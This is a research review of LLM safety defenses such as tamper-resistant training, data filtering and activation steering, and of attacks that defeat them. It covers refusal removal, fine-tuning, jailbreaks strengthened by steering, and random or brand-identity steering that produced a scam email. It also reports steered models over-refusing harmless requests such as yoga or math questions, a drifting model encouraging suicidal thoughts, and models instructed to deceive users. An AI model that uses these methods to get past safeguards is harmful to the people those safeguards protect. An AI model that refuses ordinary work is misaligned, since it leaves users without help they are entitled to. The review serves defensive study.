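Tests of the defenses against refusal removal mostly leave out fine-tuning, although an attacker with the weights can easily try it. Tamper-resistant training (TAR) was designed for this threat. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes the method. At each stage, the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful examples for several steps, then measures whether the copy prefers harmful answers to refusals. The developer uses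 the result to adjust the weights from which the attack started, so that the same attack would achieve less next time. A second part of the loss keeps ordinary answers and activations close to those of the original model.

Another method, SEAM, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. For any task, there is a direction in which changing the weights improves performance fastest. SEAM trains the model so that the direction for harmful tasks is opposite to the direction for ordinary ones. An attacker who improves the model at a harmful task should then make it worse at ordinary tasks.

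TAR greatly reduced models' general ability in the TamperBench results and in the biology tests by Che and colleagues. Kuo and colleagues found in their own tests that both methods generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions. If a developer released such a model, legitimate users would get a much weaker product and might well choose an undefended one.

The safeguards also protect against fewer attacks than they appear to. Kuo and colleagues report that simple attacks raised success rates against safeguarded models from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. They argue that the safeguards suppress harmful answers without removing the underlying knowledge, and that attackers often need only to elicit that knowledge. An attacker is also likely to try a cheap method before paying for fine-tuning.

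Kuo and colleagues propose simulating refusal removal during training, which reduced the success of their attacks by 10% to 20%. Russinovich points out that variants of refusal removal still succeeded 49% to 68% of the time in Kuo and colleagues' results.

Tests that use only fine-tuning have also undermined claims that safeguards are durable. Young cites a study that found small changes to the attack can reverse such claims, and Russinovich cites another in which fine-tuning that preserved the model's abilities defeated tamper-resistant defenses as a class. The attacker has an advantage because the developer must settle on a defense before release, while the attacker can keep trying different examples and training settings on a downloaded copy. A test that uses one fixed attack measures only the model's resistance to that attack. Russinovich therefore recalculated the refusal direction for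 each defended model before testing it, which is closer to what a real attacker would do.

### Filtering the training data

If safeguards fail because dangerous knowledge is still in the model, a developer can try to keep it out from the start by filtering documents about dangerous subjects out of the text used for the model's main training. Unlike in unlearning, the model is never trained on those documents, so it holds no suppressed copy of them for an attacker to uncover. Removing the model's refusals would then expose less, and an attacker would have to teach it the missing knowledge.

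*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. Rosati and colleagues later rescaled these models to challenge the claim that filtering slows down an attacker. Before rescaling, the filtered model needed about 150 training updates to reach 60% accuracy on the biology questions used for fine-tuning, and the unfiltered model needed about 125. After rescaling, the filtered model needed about 125 and the unfiltered model about 225, which was more than the filtered model needed either before or after rescaling.

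These figures are a good reason not to treat slow recovery as proof that knowledge is missing. They are weaker evidence about whether filtering works, because a model can memorize answers to its training questions without learning the subject. Questions held out of the fine-tuning are a better test. Rescaling the filtered model narrowed its gap to the unfiltered model on those questions but did not close it.

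Rosati and colleagues also argue more generally that excluding a set of documents guarantees only that the model hasn't learned from those documents. The model may still know useful things about the subject, because ordinary biology texts can teach much of the same material. This fits OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a model trained without the same cuts.

The order of the training data may also matter. Rosati and colleagues trained a small model, Pythia-160M, on the same amount of text for a harmless task but varied when the text appeared. The model tended to relearn the task faster when the text had come later in training. If the same holds for dangerous material in large models, material that a filter misses near the end of training would be easier to recover than material it misses at the beginning.

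A developer has to filter before the main training, so the method can't protect a model that already exists. It is also better suited to specialist knowledge than to harms such as fraud or harassment, which depend mostly on general skills that a useful model needs. Someone who has the missing documents can put them in the prompt without changing the model, and a model that is good enough at reading and reasoning may be able to use them. The filter works better against attackers who don't know which documents they need or can't get them.

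## Steering by the operator as a safeguard, and its side effects

Safeguards trained into the weights have to keep working on copies that attackers control. Whoever runs a hosted model (the operator) controls its computation and can also steer it toward safer behavior at run time. This works only while users cannot alter the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the steering.

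The simplest version of this safeguard adds a refusal vector on every request, but that makes a model refuse almost everything. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga. Most of the methods below therefore try to steer only when needed.

### Refusing only some requests

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used a refusal vector to change what the model does and a condition vector to detect the kind of request. To find a condition vector for harmful requests, they compared activations on 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with activations on ordinary instructions and took the direction that best separated the two groups.

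When a request comes in, the software measures how closely the model's activation lines up with the condition vector and compares the result with a threshold. If the result crosses the threshold, the software adds the refusal vector from then on. Otherwise it does nothing. In simplified form:

x′ = x + g·λv, where g = 1 if |c · x| / (‖c‖ ‖x‖) > θ, and g = 0 otherwise

Here x is the activation, v the refusal vector, λ its strength, c the condition vector and θ the threshold. The fraction runs from 0 to 1. In some layers harmful requests have the lower values, so the comparison is reversed.

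In the two-number model, a jailbreak version of a harmful request produced the activation (1.2, −0.5). Its refusal reading was 0.32, so the model answered. Suppose the condition vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the threshold is 0.4. The jailbreak scores 0.66 / 1.3, or 0.51, which is above the threshold, so the software adds the steering vector (1.8, 2.4). The refusal reading rises to 3.32, and the model refuses. The harmless request at (1.6, −1.2) scores 0.28, which is below the threshold, so the model answers it normally.

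Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests. The table shows the percentage that three of their models refused before and after steering.

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| OLMo | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B refused 76.2% of the harmful requests without steering, and Llama 2 13B refused 88.4%. Steering therefore brought models with weak refusal training up to roughly the level of models with ordinary safety training. Nobody in this test rewrote requests to get past the defense, so the results are weak evidence of how steering would perform against a determined attacker.

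The low refusal rates on harmless requests also depend on which harmless requests the researchers used. The test requests came from the same collection as those used to build the condition vector. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a rival method, ran conditional steering on two sets of math problems, and every model scored 0%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the condition check classified most of the problems as harmful, so the model refused to solve them. An operator would have to test the check on every kind of work its customers do.

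An operator can also combine or reverse conditions, for example by having the model refuse both hate speech and legal questions, or refuse everything except health questions. Restricting a model to one subject also worked on four kinds of request that Lee and colleagues had not used to build their vectors, including gambling and malware. It worked better when the permitted subject was very different from the others.

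For most categories, steering worked better for this kind of restriction than a prompt that told the model to answer one category and refuse the rest. The prompt was a plain instruction, so a more carefully written one might have narrowed the gap.

### Blocking one subject

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, applied a similar check to hazardous knowledge. They used a sparse autoencoder to pick out features that were much more active on hazardous text than on ordinary text. For each prompt, the software then calculates

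ρ = tokens that activate at least one chosen feature / all tokens

ρ is the fraction of a prompt's tokens that activate a chosen feature, so a 40-token question with 10 such tokens has a ρ of 0.25. If ρ is higher than it was for 95% of the ordinary passages used to set the threshold, the software sets the chosen features to a strongly negative value. Other prompts go through unchanged.

The researchers tested this guardrail on Gemma 2 2B, using 522 WMDP-Bio questions that the model answered correctly in every ordering of the four options, so the original model scored 100% by design. The guardrail lowered the score to 29.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The unlearning method RMU lowered it only to 50.0%, and an earlier autoencoder method, which suppressed features wherever they appeared without checking the whole prompt, to 59.2%. All three methods kept about 99% of the model's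 general knowledge score.

The knowledge is still in the weights, and the guardrail hides it only while the operator's software is running. Muhamed and colleagues report that their method also resists attempts to restore the knowledge by retraining the model. This resistance could help a company that fine-tunes models for customers and keeps the guardrail on afterwards.

Conditional steering and this guardrail both contain a classifier that uses the model's activations to sort requests into two groups. An operator could use the same classifier to return a standard refusal without steering. Neither paper's main comparison includes a separate input filter, so it is unclear whether steering adds anything to a good one.

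### Refusal steering against jailbreak prompts

In *Always Refuse*, a two-page student paper, Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested steering against real attempts to disguise harmful requests. They added a refusal vector to Llama 3.1 8B only during the first few steps of each reply, when a model usually commits to refusing or answering. The test set, WildJailbreak, has 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 210 harmless ones written in a similar style. The table compares steering to a guard prompt, which is a system prompt that reminds the model to act responsibly.

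| Defense | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful replies, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 5.2% | 51.9% |
| Guard prompt | 49.9% | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| Steering | 68.6% | 7.1% | 31.3% |

With steering, the model refused 19 percentage points more of the harmful requests than with the guard prompt. It refused 15 of the 210 harmless requests, compared with 14 under the guard prompt. This is the clearest comparison of a steering safeguard with a system prompt. But the guard prompt was a general reminder, which is a weak system prompt, and a prompt that described common disguises might have done better.

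Almost a third of the prompts still produced harmful content. Borah and colleagues found that steering worked well when the harmful intent was explicit but tended to fail on technical subjects, such as chemical mixtures and software exploits. A model's help could be most dangerous on these subjects.

The paper's printed formula subtracts the average activation on unsafe prompts from the average on safe ones, which is the reverse of the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. Adding such a vector should reduce refusals. The paper does not explain this discrepancy, so other researchers should repeat the result before anyone relies on it.

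### Steering against a malicious system prompt

The system prompt can also contain harmful instructions. Many providers let business customers write it, and a provider may want its model to stay honest with users even if a customer tells it to deceive them.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested steering in this situation, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. In the honesty test, the system prompt told the model that it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructed it to deflect when the affected user asked about the mistake. In another test, the system prompt told the model to be dismissive toward people in emotional distress.

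The researchers compared three ways of steering. One adds the same vector to every token. The two new methods first take a token's reading along the honesty (or compassion) direction, and change it only if it falls below a boundary. The "target" method sets every low reading to one chosen value. The "mirror" method, at full strength, reflects low readings across the boundary:

new reading = 2m − q, when q < m

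where q is the old reading and m the boundary. If the boundary is 1, a reading of 0.2 becomes 1.8, a reading of 0.9 becomes 1.1, and a reading of 1.5 stays the same. Tokens that were far off get a large correction and the rest are barely disturbed.

At their best settings, the three methods brought honesty to between about 62 and 77 out of 100 and compassion to between 71 and 78, with mostly fluent text. On MASK, a standard honesty test, the target method raised the model's score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the mirror method raised it to 75.5%. The same direction also worked on another copy of the model that someone else had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The fine-tuning had lowered that copy's MASK score to 46.2%, and the target and mirror methods raised it to 79.4% and 74.6%, respectively.

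Honesty steering can also interfere with legitimate uses. In Among Us, a game in which some players have to lie, the truthful side won 49% of games against unsteered liars. When Herbster and colleagues steered the liars toward honesty, the truthful side won 95% with the target method and 80% with the mirror method. This is good evidence that the steering is strong, but a customer who wanted a model to play the game would consider the steered model broken.

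Adding the same vector everywhere lowered the model's scores on all three tests of general ability and made it repeat itself in long conversations. The mirror method did the least damage. The target method reduced Llama's ability when used to steer for honesty, because ordinary text often fell below the boundary and the software corrected it unnecessarily. Conditional steering had a similar problem with math questions.

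Herbster and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies, including *AxBench*, found prompting more effective than steering. They attribute much of the difference to poor data for computing the steering direction and to where in the model it was applied. Their own results don't settle which is more effective, because they compared steering with an honest system prompt and with the malicious one, and a provider might have done just as well by adding its own instruction to be honest. They also argue that input filters can't catch deception that nobody asked for, a fair point in favor of steering. Neither of their tests involved refusing harmful requests, which they leave to later work.

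### Keeping a model in its usual character

Some jailbreaks ask a model to play a character who would say anything. An operator might counter these by controlling the model's character rather than its refusals. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere introduced persona vectors, which represent traits such as sycophancy. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an automated process starts from a plain description of a trait and computes its vector as a difference between average activations. An operator can then monitor how strongly the trait appears, or subtract the vector to suppress it. Subtraction could, for example, counteract a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident.

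An attacker with white-box access could add such a vector instead. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Ghandeharioun and colleagues that found persona steering more effective than prompting at drawing out harmful behavior.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a single direction in a chat model's activations that separates its normal character from all others. They had three models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded 1,200 replies for each character. The assistant axis is the average activation when the model answers as itself, minus the average when it is fully playing a character. Requests for code or how-to advice kept the models near the assistant end. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, tended to move them away from it. In one test with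 a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

Their safeguard, activation capping, puts a floor under the reading:

x′ = x + max(0, τ − a · x) a

where a is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the floor. With a floor of 2, a reading of 0.5 rises to 2 and a reading of 3 stays the same. Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful and bizarre replies, including replies to character-based jailbreaks, without reducing the models' abilities.

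The floor may be too high for languages other than English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B, one of the three models in the original study. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. In all 30 languages other than English, the model's normal state was already below the English floor. Capping would therefore change ordinary answers in those languages, most of all in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not test capping itself, so its effect on the quality of the answers is unknown.

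Yoo and colleagues also tested ordinary steering along the axis, using 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages, combined with a jailbreak that told the model to play a harmful character. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help 51.1% of the time. The strongest steering toward the assistant lowered this to 22.9%, and steering away from it raised the rate to as much as 57.7%. It made little difference whether the axis came from English or from the language of the request, which gave a rate only 2.1 points higher when steering away from the assistant. The English direction therefore seems usable in other languages, but an operator would need to set the floor separately for each one.

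### Weaker refusals as a side effect

Operators also steer models for reasons other than safety, such as making them more helpful or getting answers in a fixed format. Xiong and colleagues tested whether this helps attackers who can send only text. They steered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, either toward compliance or toward JSON, a format that other programs can read. Both steering vectors came from harmless data and worked as intended. Compliance steering reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% in Gemma 7B, and JSON steering raised the share of valid output from 61% to 74% in Llama 2 7B.

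Safety fell much more than these gains would suggest. Compliance steering made Llama 3 8B refuse 2 percentage points fewer harmless requests, but it also raised the model's rate of harmful answers to 400 plainly worded HarmBench requests from 2% to 38.5%. That isn't very surprising, because the compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. The JSON result is more worrying for operators, because that vector had no obvious connection to refusal and still raised Llama 2 7B's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%.

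Steering also made jailbreak prompts more effective. An automated method that rewrites requests succeeded against the original Llama 2 7B 77% of the time. The rate rose to 95% with compliance steering and to 88.75% with JSON steering. Two other automated methods also succeeded more often with steering, but those tests had only 50 requests each. The smallest increase, from 10% to 14%, is a difference of two requests.

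Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's probabilities most at the first few tokens of a reply. Steering that makes a model more likely to open with "Sure" or the first symbol of a JSON file also makes it less likely to open with a refusal, and the rest of the reply tends to follow from the opening. This explanation is plausible, but prompting the model to answer in JSON might have a similar effect. The main experiments compare steered models with unsteered ones, so they don't show whether prompting for the format would be safer.

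In a preliminary test, including harmful prompts in the data used to compute the vector reduced the damage. Goyal and Daumé give a reason to be cautious about such fixes in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. They steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used five steering methods, all set up to keep the models refusing requests that really are harmful. The table shows the percentage before steering and the range across the five methods afterwards. The last column uses 25 jailbreak prompts, each combined with 100 harmful requests.

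| Model | Harmless but suspicious requests answered | Safe replies to harmful requests | Safe replies with jailbreaks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 88–94 | 97 → 87–98 | 55 → 25–36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 88–94 | 88 → 85–93 | 60 → 42–55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 84–100 | 95 → 87–96 | 92 → 77–84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 72–81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44–50 |

Most of the steered models would have passed an ordinary safety test, because their replies to plainly harmful requests were about as safe as before. Their general knowledge, math and fluency also mostly held up. With jailbreaks added, however, every method made every model less safe. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of safe replies fell by 19 to 30 percentage points.

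Goyal and Daumé found a likely cause in the model's activations. A jailbreak makes the activations for a harmful request more like those for a harmless one, so a vector that encourages the model to answer harmless requests also pushes it to answer the disguised harmful one. Training the vector on plainly harmful requests doesn't fix this, because their activations differ from those of disguised requests. An operator could add known jailbreaks to the training data, but the protection might not extend to new ones.

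### Harmless concepts and random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, found that steering can weaken refusals even when its direction has nothing to do with compliance. They tried 1,000 random directions on each of 100 harmful requests. On average, Llama 3 8B complied 17% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B complied 10% of the time. A language model judged the replies and counted nonsense as safe, so nonsense replies don't explain the result.

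They then steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, most of which represented ordinary concepts, and the model complied 11% of the time. Of these features, 668 overcame refusal on at least five of the requests. The most effective one, which represented brand identity, overcame it on 49.

These findings seem to conflict with earlier controls. Removing a random direction did not increase unsafe compliance in the security tests by Isaac and Gervais, and Anthropic saw no harmful actions when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with random features. The size of the disturbance probably explains much of the difference. An activation with thousands of numbers usually has only a tiny component along a random direction, so removing it changes very little, whereas Korznikov and colleagues added vectors longer than a typical activation. Anthropic's test also differed in using a much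 stronger model and examining a different kind of behavior. Weak steering in a harmless direction may therefore be much safer than these averages suggest.

Steering can also cause unintended refusals. In one example from *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, steered to show less self-awareness, refused to explain the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company". It also refused when steered with a vector adjusted to reduce such problems. This is a single example, but an operator who checked only for harmful answers would miss such refusals.

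### Steering offered as a service

A provider could let customers do the steering themselves, as the company Goodfire did with a public service where users could steer Llama 3.1 8B by choosing features from a sparse autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues used it to strengthen the brand-identity feature, leaving the service's other settings at their defaults. The model then wrote a scam email asking for a social security number, after stating that it would not. It also complied with another harmful request by treating it as fiction. The paper shows only a few such cases and gives no success rate for the service.

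Goodfire's users gained little from this, since anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B and remove its refusals directly. The same feature on a closed model would matter more, because it would give customers some of the benefits of white-box access on a stronger model than they could download.

Customers would still have less control than if they held the weights. The provider chooses which vectors to offer and how strongly customers can apply them, keeps its usual oversight of accounts, and can withdraw the feature. A fixed menu would exclude custom attack vectors, including those that Korznikov and colleagues made by combining random directions that had worked on a single request. Those vectors raised compliance on other requests to 63.4% in Falcon3 7B and 50.4% in Llama 3 70B, though they made Qwen 2.5 32B less compliant than random directions did. However, a fixed menu would not have excluded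 the vector for brand identity.

Testing the menu in advance is also difficult. A feature that overcame refusal on one request often failed on others, so a provider can't establish that a feature is safe by testing it on a short list of harmful prompts. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the vector or its strength changes. A menu of 1,000 features at five strengths would have 5,000 settings to test, or about 12.5 million if customers could combine two features. A separate classifier that checks the replies may be more practical, because steering the main model doesn't alter the classifier.

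No study seems to have measured how much customers of such a service would gain over the best prompting alone. The closest evidence is from Xiong and colleagues, who found that adding compliance steering to automated jailbreaks raised compliance from 77% to 95% on Llama 2 7B. A customer who could apply that steering would gain 18 points over a fairly strong prompt attack. However, the figure measures compliance on an old, small model, and a provider could choose not to offer compliance steering. JSON steering, which a provider would have good reason to offer, still added about 12 points.
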